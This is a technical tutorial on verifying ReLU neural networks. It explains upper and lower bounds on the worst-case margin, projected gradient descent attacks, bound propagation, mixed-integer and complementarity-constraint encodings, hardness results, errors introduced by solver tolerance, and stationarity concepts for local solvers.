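# Finding adversarial inputs and bounding a ReLU network's worst-case output with complementarity constraints

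## Worst-case output, adversarial inputs and the two kinds of bound

Neural network verification is the study of whether a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, not just the inputs someone tested. In the standard example, an image classifier labels a picture correctly, but the label changes when someone shifts each pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial input. Testing can find one, but it cannot show that none exists, because the possible alterations form a continuum.

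Verification treats this as an optimisation problem of finding the permitted alteration on which the classifier does worst. Solving it exactly takes too long on large networks, so many methods instead compute an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case value. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) computes the upper bound by rewriting the network as smooth constraints in which paired nonnegative quantities must multiply to zero (complementarity constraints), then passing the problem to a fast local solver. How useful the solver's answer is depends on whether it lies above or below the true worst-case value.

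### The network and the quantity to minimise

A feedforward ReLU network passes an input vector $x$ through $L$ layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W^{(k)}$ and adds a vector of biases $b^{(k)}$, both left constant once training ends. Every layer except the last then replaces negative entries by zero:

$$\hat z^{(0)} = x, \qquad z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} \hat z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} \;\; (k = 1,\dots,L), \qquad \hat z^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}) \;\; (k = 1,\dots,L-1).$$

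The function $\max(0,z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron with positive input $z$ is active and passes $z$ on unchanged; with negative input it is inactive and outputs zero. The activation pattern records which neurons are active. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is an affine function of $x$ (linear plus a constant). The difficulty is that the pattern can change as $x$ changes.

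The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Let $y$ be the correct class and $a$ some wrong one. The specification is the margin between them,

$$f(x) = z_y^{(L)} - z_a^{(L)},$$

and the property holds at $x$ when $f(x) \ge 0$. A classifier with ten classes has nine wrong ones and so nine margins to check. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, solve one problem per wrong class and certify an image only if every answer is positive.

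The allowed set $C$ contains the inputs under consideration, usually everything within a distance $\delta$ of a given input $x_0$:

$$C = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \delta\}.$$

The common choice is $p = \infty$, which lets each coordinate move by at most $\delta$ independently of the others, so that $C$ is a box. The worst-case output is then

$$f^* = \min_{x \in C} f(x).$$

If $f^* \ge 0$ the property holds everywhere in $C$. If $f^* < 0$, some allowed input violates it.

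### What each bound can prove

Running any allowed input $x$ through the network gives a value $f(x)$ that is at least $f^*$, the minimum over all allowed inputs. So $f(x)$ is an upper bound on the worst-case output, however $x$ was found. A random guess gives a valid upper bound, although probably a poor one.

When the upper bound is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm with one forward pass. A positive upper bound does not prove that the network is safe, because it comes from only one input and $f^*$ may still be negative.

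A lower bound is a number we can prove is at most $f^*$, using an argument that covers all of $C$. A positive lower bound certifies the network on $C$, because every allowed input then has a positive margin. If the lower bound is negative, a counterexample may exist, or the argument may just have been too crude.

Suppose that $f^* = -0.3$, the best input an attack has found gives $f = 0.1$, and a bounding method certifies a lower bound of $-0.9$. The network is unsafe, but these results show only that $-0.9 \le f^* \le 0.1$, so the verdict is "undecided". A safe network with $f^* = 0.05$ could have produced the same two numbers. Improving the lower bound will never settle the unsafe case, since no valid lower bound exceeds $-0.3$. A better attack could settle it by finding any allowed input with $f$ below zero, even if that input does not attain the minimum.

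### Papers that maximise

Much of the literature maximises $-f$ instead of minimising $f$, which swaps the upper and lower bounds. For example, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, maximise the wrong class's score minus the correct one's. In the example above, the true maximum is then $0.3$, the attack's input gives a lower bound of $-0.1$, and the certificate gives an upper bound of $0.9$. Salman and colleagues also report the smallest perturbation that changes the label and the share of test images that an attacker can flip. An attack gives an upper bound on the first and a lower bound on the second.

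| Quantity | Bound from an attack | Bound from a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin, $f^*$ | upper (0.1) | lower (−0.9) |
| Largest value of $-f$ | lower (−0.1) | upper (0.9) |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the label | upper | lower |
| Share of test images an attacker can flip | lower | upper |

An attack always comes with an actual input, and that is the quickest way to tell which bound a paper is reporting.

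### Projected gradient descent

The usual source of upper bounds is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that walks the input downhill on $f$ and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_C\!\left(x^t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla f(x^t)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_C$ is the projection onto $C$. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the same rule with a plus sign, because there the attack climbs a loss.

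The sign function suits the box shape of $C$. If each coordinate may move by at most $\alpha$, the change in $f$ is approximately the sum of each coordinate's move times its partial derivative. This sum is lowest when every coordinate moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative. The box also makes projection simple, because each coordinate is just clipped to the interval from $x_{0,i} - \delta$ to $x_{0,i} + \delta$. A pixel that starts at $0.50$ with $\delta = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ can fall for three steps, and on the fourth the projection returns it from $0.46$ to $0.47$. For images, *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) also clips to the valid range of pixel values, so that the result is still a valid image.

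A single run of PGD can stop at a point where no small step lowers the value, so users restart it from random points and keep the lowest value found. In one experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 uniformly random points around each example, continuing until the loss levelled off. They also suggested that attacks using gradients are "in some sense, universal" for current practice, because first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning. This claim concerns the attacks a network is likely to face and does not give a lower bound on $f^*$.

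If PGD maximizes a training loss, the loss itself does not bound $f^*$, so one has to evaluate $f$ at the inputs PGD visited to get an upper bound. This bound is valid even when PGD finds no counterexample. Li and colleagues write that PGD "fails to produce valid upper bounds whenever no counterexample is found", but this contradicts their own proof that the value of $f$ at any allowed input bounds $f^*$ from above, since PGD's last input is allowed. The bound may be loose, and one has to measure how loose it is.

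### Bound propagation and unstable neurons

Lower bounds usually come from bound propagation, a family of fast methods that includes CROWN. Salman and colleagues describe how these methods work. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$ for every network input in $C$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active throughout $C$ and its output equals $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is inactive throughout $C$ and its output is zero. If $l < 0 < u$, the bounds allow both states, so the neuron is called unstable and the method encloses its output between two straight lines. The upper line is $\frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$, which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, which CROWN chooses separately for each neuron. Since a weighted sum of linear bounds is also a linear bound, the method can substitute one layer into the next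 until the bounds depend only on the network's input. It does this for the neurons of each layer in turn, which gives every $l$ and $u$, and then for the margin. The result is a linear function $a^\top x + c$ that never exceeds $f$ on $C$. Over an $\ell_\infty$ box, its minimum is $a^\top x_0 + c - \delta \|a\|_1$.

One of Anderson and colleagues' examples is a neuron with $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and both inputs between 0 and 1. Its range is $[-1.5, 0.5]$, so it is unstable. If the inputs could reach only $0.7$, the range would end at $-0.1$ and the neuron would always be inactive. Whether a neuron counts as unstable therefore depends on the size of the allowed set. It also depends on the quality of the bounds, because a crude range can make a neuron look unstable when it never switches.

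The straight-line relaxation loses information at every unstable neuron, and the losses accumulate. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best lower bounds available to methods that relax one layer at a time. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a much faster method. The smallest label-changing perturbation that PGD found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the faster method could certify. An undecided band like the one in the numerical example is therefore ordinary, and the gap alone does not show which of the two bounds is loose.

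### An exact encoding with binary variables

Mixed-integer programming (MIP), which is optimisation over linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can close the gap in principle. Its standard encoding of an unstable ReLU, known as big-M, introduces one binary variable $s$:

$$\hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \le z - l(1 - s), \qquad \hat z \le u\,s, \qquad s \in \{0,1\}.$$

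With $s = 1$, the first and third constraints force $\hat z = z$, and the second then requires $z \ge 0$, so the neuron is active. With $s = 0$, the second and fourth force $\hat z = 0$, and the first then requires $z \le 0$, so the neuron is inactive. In each case, the remaining constraint only repeats a known bound. Stable neurons need no binary variable. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used one very large constant $M$ in place of $l$ and $u$, which explains the name "big-M".

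The constants matter because a MIP solver typically begins by letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. In Anderson and colleagues' example, the input $(1, 0)$ gives $z = -0.5$ and a true output of zero, but the relaxed constraints with $s = 0.5$ allow an output of $0.25$. The upper line of bound propagation allows the same value at that point. The error can be much larger for a neuron with more inputs. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between $-1$ and $1$, the relaxation permits an output of 50 at an allowed input where the true output is zero. A MIP solver removes such errors by fixing binary variables and solving again, and given enough time it returns $f^*$ with a proof. With $n$ unstable neurons, it has up to $2^n$ settings of the binary variables to rule out.

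### NP-completeness and fast local methods

Katz and colleagues gave a reason to expect that no method can avoid that growth in every case. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output satisfies others. Membership in NP means that a "yes" answer has a short proof, in this case an input that can be checked by running it through the network. Completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every other problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

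Their proof builds a network out of a logical formula. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause has at least one true alternative. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 otherwise, and it needs a single ReLU. Adding up these expressions gives a network whose output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

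Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out two gaps in the original proof. It never showed that a suitable input can be written with a manageable number of digits, and its treatment of inputs near 0 and 1 was faulty. They repaired both and found that the problem is still NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the activation pattern, because once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

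A local method that always finished in polynomial time and always found a negative value of $f$ when one existed would solve an NP-complete problem. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time local method must therefore return a positive number on some networks where $f^*$ is negative. Asking for less precision does not help in general, because approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

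Exact verification can be hard even when a network's weights are not precisely tuned. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds small random noise to every weight and bias. In his construction, the difference between safe and unsafe networks grows in proportion to the number of clauses, fast enough that the noise almost never changes the answer. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier can then have polynomial expected running time on every noisy network of this kind.

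These theorems concern networks designed to be hard, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. A local solver may therefore come close to $f^*$ on the networks people train in practice, but only experiments can show how often. Even if the solver finds $f^*$ exactly on a safe network, the positive value it returns does not prove that the network is safe. That proof has to come from a lower bound on $f^*$.

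## Writing a ReLU network exactly with complementarity constraints

Local solvers for nonlinear programs use derivatives, and $\max(0,z)$ has no derivative at $z=0$. The big-M encoding avoids this problem with a binary variable, which local solvers cannot handle. Complementarity constraints replace the binary variable with two continuous variables whose product must be zero.

### Two nonnegative numbers for each neuron

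The encoding splits a neuron's input $z$ into a positive part $p$ and a negative part $q$:

$$z = p - q, \qquad \hat z = p, \qquad p \ge 0, \quad q \ge 0, \quad pq = 0.$$

If $p > 0$, then $q = 0$, so $z = p$ and the neuron passes its input on unchanged. If $q > 0$, then $p = 0$, so $z = -q$ is negative and the output is zero. If both are zero, $z = 0$ and the output is zero, which is correct whether we count the neuron as active or inactive. Each $z$ therefore has exactly one admissible pair $(p, q)$, with $p = \max(0,z)$ and $q = \max(0,-z)$. An input of $3$ gives $(3, 0)$ and an input of $-2$ gives $(0, 2)$.

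The pair $(5, 2)$ also satisfies $p - q = 3$, so without the product condition the neuron could output 5 on an input of 3.

Constraints of this kind are common in robotics. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot touching a surface, where the two quantities are the contact force and the gap between the robot and the surface. There is no force across a gap, so at least one of the two quantities is always zero.

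The same conditions come out of a small optimisation problem. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the nonnegative number closest to $z$, that is, the projection of $z$ onto the nonnegative numbers:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \arg\min_{p \ge 0} \tfrac12 (p - z)^2.$$

Attaching a multiplier $q \ge 0$ to the constraint $p \ge 0$ gives the Lagrangian $\tfrac12(p-z)^2 - qp$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ must be zero at the minimum, so $p - z - q = 0$, or $z = p - q$. The remaining optimality conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions) are $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$. The problem is convex, so these conditions hold only at its minimum. When $z = -2$, for example, the constraint keeps $p$ from falling below zero, and $q = 2$ is the slope of the objective at $p = 0$.

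Li and colleagues use this derivation in *E-Globe* but print the derivative condition as $p - z + q = 0$. This sign error causes problems in their worked example below.

### The full program

Replacing every undecided ReLU in this way gives the complementarity program, which papers abbreviate as NLP-CC or MPCC:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min \quad & z_y^{(L)} - z_a^{(L)} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x \in C, \qquad \hat z^{(0)} = x, \\
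& z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} \hat z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} && (k = 1, \dots, L), \\
& \hat z_j^{(k)} = z_j^{(k)} && \text{if } l_j^{(k)} \ge 0, \\
& \hat z_j^{(k)} = 0 && \text{if } u_j^{(k)} \le 0, \\
& z_j^{(k)} = p_j^{(k)} - q_j^{(k)}, \quad \hat z_j^{(k)} = p_j^{(k)}, \\
& p_j^{(k)},\, q_j^{(k)} \ge 0, \quad p_j^{(k)} q_j^{(k)} \le 0 && \text{if } l_j^{(k)} < 0 < u_j^{(k)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The product condition appears as $pq \le 0$ because $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative, so their product cannot be negative anyway.

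Only unstable neurons need the product, because a linear equation fixes the output of a stable one. Adding a product for stable neurons would not change the set of solutions, but it would give the solver another nonconvex constraint. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses one complementarity constraint for every hidden neuron and notes that this soon makes the problem intractable. Leaving out the product for stable neurons requires valid bounds. If a faulty bound marks a neuron as always active when it can be inactive, the program will pass negative values through it and no longer describe the network.

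For a network with $d$ inputs, $m$ outputs and $H$ hidden neurons, $n$ of them unstable, the program has $d + 2H + m + 2n$ variables: the inputs, the values before and after each hidden ReLU, the outputs, and a pair $(p, q)$ for each unstable neuron. It has $2H + m + n$ equations and $n$ product constraints, plus bounds on $x$, $p$ and $q$. Li and colleagues' network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and 10 outputs. If 40 of its neurons were unstable, there would be 1,074 variables, 250 equations and 40 products. The equations would leave 824 degrees of freedom, and the products would reduce that to 784, which is the number of inputs, as expected if the inputs determine every other variable.

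The integer version uses the same split. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, write both programs with the equation $z = p - q$. In place of $pq \le 0$, the integer program has the big-M constraints, here with a binary variable $t$ and constants $M_p$ and $M_q$:

$$0 \le p \le M_p(1 - t), \qquad 0 \le q \le M_q\, t, \qquad t \in \{0,1\}.$$

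In the plane with $p$ on one axis and $q$ on the other, the complementarity constraint allows only the two half-axes, which form an L. The integer program allows the same L, cut off at $M_p$ and $M_q$. When an integer solver lets $t$ take any value between 0 and 1, the allowed region becomes the triangle $p/M_p + q/M_q \le 1$. With $M_p = u$ and $M_q = -l$, the sloping side of this triangle is the upper line that bound propagation draws over an unstable ReLU. The complementarity program keeps the L and needs no large constants, but the L is not convex.

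### Why every feasible point is a network evaluation

For each input $x$ in $C$, the program has exactly one feasible point, and its objective value is $f(x)$. The proof goes layer by layer. The input determines $z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$. For each unstable neuron in that layer, the three cases above show that the only solution is $p = \max(0, z)$, and for each stable neuron the linear equation gives the same value as the ReLU. So $\hat z^{(1)}$ is exactly what the network computes. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, so the last layer produces the network's scores.

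Aydinoglu and colleagues prove uniqueness for all the neurons at once. They stack the outputs into one vector $\lambda$ and write the whole network as a linear complementarity problem, in which $\lambda$ and $F\lambda + c$ must both be nonnegative and each pair of matching entries must have product zero. Each layer depends only on the one before, so the matrix $F$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal. Every determinant formed from matching rows and columns of $F$ is therefore 1. By a standard theorem, the problem has exactly one solution for every $c$ when all these determinants are positive.

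The objective at any feasible point is therefore an upper bound on $f^*$, and its lowest value over all feasible points is $f^*$. One can easily find a feasible starting point by running any allowed input through the network and reading off each $p$ and $q$.

Writing the network with complementarity constraints does not make the minimum easier to find, because the exact program is still nonconvex. For a neuron with $z = x$, the input $x = 1$ gives $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ and the input $x = -1$ gives $(0, 1)$. The midpoint of these two feasible points is $x = 0$ with $(p, q) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is infeasible because $pq = \tfrac14$ instead of $0$. Finding the program's global minimum is just as hard as exact verification.

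### From surrogate models to verification

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer studied optimisation problems in which a trained network replaces something slow to compute, such as a simulation of an engine's emissions. Verification was not their main interest, but adversarial attacks on digit classifiers were one of their three applications. They turned to complementarity constraints after Ipopt, a widely used local solver, had trouble converging when they passed it the ReLU network as an ordinary function.

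Aydinoglu and colleagues wrote a ReLU network as a complementarity problem, to study the stability of controllers, a year before Yang and colleagues, who call the formulation new. Yang and colleagues added an objective to minimise over the network and a local solver to do it. They also replaced the constraints on the separate products with one constraint on their sum, $\sum p_j q_j \le 0$. The two versions are equivalent, because a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is, but they preferred the sum because it converges better in practice. The signs in the paper's full program are correct, but the line that introduces the slack variable has the wrong sign on the bias.

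Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024) bring the encoding to verification in *LEVIS*, citing the 2022 journal version, and use it to search for the nearest adversarial input. They write it in the $p$ and $q$ form above and loosen the product condition to $pq \le \tau$, suggesting $\tau = 10^{-5}$. They also say that this formulation reduces the complexity "from an NP-hard integer formulation to polynomial scaling". This can only be true of a local solver's work, because with $\tau = 0$ the complementarity program has the same global minimum as the integer one, so finding that minimum is still NP-hard.

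*E-Globe* followed in 2026, and three of its five authors had also worked on *LEVIS*. Li and colleagues apply the product condition only to unstable neurons and solve the program repeatedly inside a branch-and-bound search.

### The same product in semidefinite relaxations

The product condition entered verification earlier, in work on the opposite bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe a ReLU with input $z$ and output $\hat z$ by three conditions:

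$$\hat z(\hat z - z) = 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \ge 0.$$

With $p = \hat z$ and $q = \hat z - z$, this is the encoding above. Raghunathan and colleagues relax it instead of searching it. They collect the number 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs in a vector $v$ and form the matrix $P = vv^\top$, which contains every pairwise product of the entries of $v$. The condition $\hat z^2 = \hat z z$ is linear in the entries of $P$. The only nonconvex requirement left is that $P$ have rank one, meaning that it comes from a single vector. They replace this with the weaker requirement that $P$ be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). The resulting semidefinite program is convex, so a solver can find its global optimum.

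The relaxation allows every true network evaluation as well as other points, so its optimum is a lower bound on $f^*$. Raghunathan and colleagues call it an upper bound because they maximise $-f$.

Some of the extra matrices are averages of true evaluations, such as an equal mixture of $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. These don't lower the minimum, since an average of values of $f$ cannot be lower than $f^*$. The gap comes from the matrices that are not such averages. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown et al., 2022) closes the gap by requiring that $P$ factor as $BB^\top$ with no negative entry in $B$. The resulting program is convex and exact, but even checking whether a given matrix has such a factorisation is NP-hard.

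A compromise that takes less computation is to require that $P$ be positive semidefinite and that its own entries be nonnegative. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the basic semidefinite one. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) computed this bound for 100 ReLU networks and matched the exact optimum in 95% of instances. To make the computation practical, it also uses a local solver on a factorised version of the relaxation. A local minimum of the factorised version is a valid lower bound only once a further calculation proves that it is global. In the complementarity program, any feasible point gives an upper bound without such a proof.

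### A two-neuron example

Li and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a network that has one input and two hidden neurons:

$$\min_{-1 \le x \le 1} \; \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x) + 0.1.$$

The first neuron's input ranges from $-3$ to $1$ and the second's from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, so both are unstable. The complementarity program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min \quad & p_1 - 2p_2 + 0.1 \\
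\text{subject to} \quad & 2x - 1 = p_1 - q_1, \qquad 0.5 - x = p_2 - q_2, \\
& p_1, q_1, p_2, q_2 \ge 0, \qquad p_1 q_1 = p_2 q_2 = 0, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

At $x = -1$ the first neuron's input is $-3$, so $p_1 = 0$ and $q_1 = 3$. The second neuron's input is $1.5$, so $p_2 = 1.5$ and $q_2 = 0$. The objective is $0 - 3 + 0.1 = -2.9$.

This is the minimum, because the output rises in a straight line from the left end of the interval. Both neurons switch at $x = 0.5$. Below that point only the second is active, and the output is $-2(0.5 - x) + 0.1 = 2x - 0.9$. Above it only the first is active, and the output is $2x - 1 + 0.1$, which is also $2x - 0.9$, so the two kinks cancel. The example shows how to write the constraints, but it cannot show whether a local solver would get stuck, because the line has no other local minimum.

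In their appendix on this example, Li and colleagues write $z = \hat z + t$ with $\hat z$ and $t$ nonnegative, where $t$ plays the role of $q$, repeating the sign error from their optimality conditions. A sum of two nonnegative numbers cannot be negative, so the printed constraints require both $2x - 1 \ge 0$ and $0.5 - x \ge 0$. Only $x = 0.5$ satisfies both, so the printed program would give a minimum of $0.1$ for a network whose true minimum is $-2.9$. In a network where positive ReLU inputs remained possible, the error would also allow an input of 3 to be split as $\hat z = 0$, $t = 3$, giving a ReLU output of zero. Writing $z = \hat z - t$ fixes both problems, and the encoding in the main text of *E-Globe* already has the correct sign.

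### The error from a tolerance

Numerical solvers have difficulty holding a product at exactly zero, so in practice the condition becomes $pq \le \tau$ for a small positive $\tau$. Li and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$ and say the effect on the upper bound is negligible (below $10^{-5}$).

We can work out the largest possible error for one neuron. Substituting $q = p - z$ gives $p^2 - zp \le \tau$, and so

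$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{z + \sqrt{z^2 + 4\tau}}{2}.$$

The neuron's output can exceed the true output but never fall below it. The largest excess $e$ satisfies $e(e + |z|) = \tau$. At $z = 0$ this gives $e = \sqrt\tau$. When $|z|$ is much larger than $\sqrt\tau$, $e$ is about $\tau/|z|$.

| Neuron input $z$ (either sign) | Largest excess, $\tau = 10^{-5}$ | Largest excess, $\tau = 10^{-8}$ |
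|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

With $\tau = 10^{-5}$, a single neuron stays within Li and colleagues' figure only if its input is about 1 or more in absolute value. A neuron whose input is exactly zero exceeds the figure tenfold even with $\tau = 10^{-8}$, and needs $\tau = 10^{-10}$ to meet it. Later weights can enlarge the error, and errors from many neurons can add up. If 100 neurons in the last hidden layer all had inputs of zero and entered $f$ with weight $-1$, a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ on each product could lower the objective by $0.32$. With Yang and colleagues' single constraint on the sum, the same tolerance could lower it by at most $0.032$. The claim that the effect is negligible may well hold for networks where few neurons have inputs near zero, but it is not guaranteed.

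Writing $pq \le 0$ does not remove the problem, because solvers stop once their constraints are nearly satisfied. Yang and colleagues, for example, accepted solutions with violations of up to $10^{-6}$, which allows an error of $0.001$ at a neuron whose input is zero.

These errors do not tend to average out, because the solver is minimising. It can lower the objective most by using all the slack where a higher output reduces the objective and none where a higher output increases it. In the two-neuron example with $\tau = 10^{-5}$, it can raise $p_2$ slightly above $1.5$ and leave $p_1$ at zero. The reported minimum is then about $-2.900013$, below the true minimum of $-2.9$.

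That difference hardly matters, but near zero a similar one can change the verdict. Consider two identical hidden neurons that enter the output with opposite signs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.002, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The network outputs $0.002$ everywhere and is safe. With $\tau = 10^{-5}$, the solver can return $x = 0$ with the first neuron's output at $0$ and the second's at $0.0032$, which gives an objective of about $-0.0012$. Anyone who read this value as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that the network is unsafe.

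The tolerance enlarges the feasible set, so the global minimum over that set may be below $f^*$. That minimum would be a valid lower bound on $f^*$, but a local solver cannot verify that it has found the global minimum, so its reported objective is not guaranteed to bound $f^*$ from above or below. Li and colleagues proved that the program gives sound upper bounds, but their proof applies only to points that satisfy the constraints exactly, which the solver's $p$ and $q$ may not do.

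The remedy is to keep only the input $x$ that the solver returns, clip it to $C$ in case it lies slightly outside, and run it through the original network. The resulting $f(x)$ is a valid upper bound, up to floating-point rounding, whatever values the solver gave $p$ and $q$. In the last example, this gives $f(x) = 0.002$, and the false counterexample disappears.

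## How local solvers treat the program and where they can stop

A local solver moves from a starting point to better ones and stops when the derivatives indicate that no further improvement is available nearby. In a smooth problem without constraints, this means the gradient is close to zero. With constraints, it means the KKT conditions nearly hold, so the constraints block almost any remaining first-order improvement. Neither test is reliable on ReLU networks.

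### Passing the raw network to the solver

Yang and colleagues first passed the raw network to Ipopt. This needs no variables for the hidden neurons, so the problem stays small. On one engine-design problem, Ipopt had not stopped after 3,000 iterations. It moved back and forth between points with similar objective values while the violation of its optimality conditions stayed high. With swish neurons, whose activation $a/(1+e^{-\beta a})$ is smooth, Ipopt converged in 25 iterations.

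The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows how this can happen. Its minimum is at zero, but its slope is $1$ to the right and $-1$ to the left. A solver at $x = 10^{-6}$ has almost reached the minimum but still computes a slope of $1$, so a test for a small gradient fails however close to zero it gets.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the kinks were at least part of the cause, and the swish run supports this, though it is only one comparison. Switching to swish does not help verify a ReLU network, because a network with swish neurons is a different function and may have a different worst input.

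### Why constraint qualifications fail

The complementarity program contains only smooth functions, but its constraints cause a problem for the KKT conditions, which are a reliable test only if the constraints satisfy a constraint qualification. A constraint qualification ensures that the constraints' linear approximations describe the feasible set near the point being tested. Two standard ones are the linear independence qualification (LICQ) and the Mangasarian-Fromovitz qualification (MFCQ). LICQ requires the gradients of all active constraints (those holding with equality) to be linearly independent. MFCQ requires a direction that moves strictly inside every active inequality at once, to first order.

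For one neuron the inequalities are $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq \le 0$. No point satisfies all three strictly, because $p > 0$ and $q > 0$ make the product positive. At the feasible point $(p,q) = (2,0)$, the active constraints are $q \ge 0$ and $pq \le 0$. The gradients of $q$ and $pq$ are $(0,1)$ and $(q,p) = (0,2)$, which are parallel, so LICQ fails. MFCQ would need a direction that raises $q$ and lowers $pq$, but raising $q$ also raises $pq$. At $(0,0)$ the gradient of the product is zero, so no direction lowers it to first order. Both qualifications therefore fail at every feasible point.

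The solver's multipliers can then grow without limit. At $(2,0)$, let $\nu$ be the multiplier of $q \ge 0$ and $\sigma$ the multiplier of $pq \le 0$. Only $\nu - 2\sigma$ enters the optimality conditions, so $(\nu,\sigma) = (0,1)$ and $(200,101)$ are equally good. At $(0,0)$, the linear approximation of the product constraint is $0 \le 0$, so the solver can raise $p$ and $q$ together, which the true constraint forbids. The convergence conditions of standard methods generally fail for such programs, as Jayswal and Kumar (2026) point out in *Neural network model for mathematical programming problems with complementary constraints*.

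### Five kinds of stationary point

Because the ordinary theory does not apply, specialists classify stopping points by the multipliers of $p$ and $q$, leaving out the product. To find these, we add to the objective every network equation and every active input bound, each times its own multiplier. We choose these other multipliers so that the derivatives of the sum with respect to every variable except the $p_j$ and $q_j$ are zero. The remaining derivatives, $\eta_j$ for $p_j$ and $\zeta_j$ for $q_j$, are the multipliers of $p$ and $q$. A negative $\eta_j$ means that raising $p_j$ from zero would lower the objective.

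Every definition based on multipliers requires $\eta_j = 0$ where $p_j > 0$ and $\zeta_j = 0$ where $q_j > 0$. They differ only at biactive neurons, where $p_j = q_j = 0$:

| Kind of stationarity | Requirement at each biactive neuron |
|---|---|
| Weak (W) | none |
| Clarke (C) | $\eta\zeta \ge 0$ |
| Mordukhovich (M) | $\eta$ and $\zeta$ both positive, or at least one of them zero |
| Strong (S) | $\eta \ge 0$ and $\zeta \ge 0$ |

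Strong stationarity implies M, which implies C, which implies weak. If there are no biactive neurons, all four coincide.

B-stationarity, named after Bouligand, requires that no feasible direction lower the objective to first order. When $f$ is a margin and $C$ is a box, $f$ is piecewise linear, so a B-stationary point is a local minimum. We can also test for B-stationarity with multipliers, but we must solve a separate linear program for each way of declaring the biactive neurons active or inactive, and $b$ biactive neurons give up to $2^b$ programs. Strong stationarity requires one set of multipliers that works for all of these programs, so it implies B-stationarity. The two are equivalent if the gradients of all the active constraints other than the products are linearly independent (MPCC-LICQ), because the multipliers are then unique.

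The smallest useful test is to minimise $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $-1 \le x \le 1$. The objective is $-p$, so at $x = 0$ the multipliers are $\eta = -1$ and $\zeta = 0$. Because $\zeta$ is zero, the point is both C-stationary and M-stationary. It is not strongly stationary, because $\eta$ is negative. It is not B-stationary either, since moving to $x = 0.1$ lowers the objective to $-0.1$. The true minimum is $-1$, at $x = 1$.

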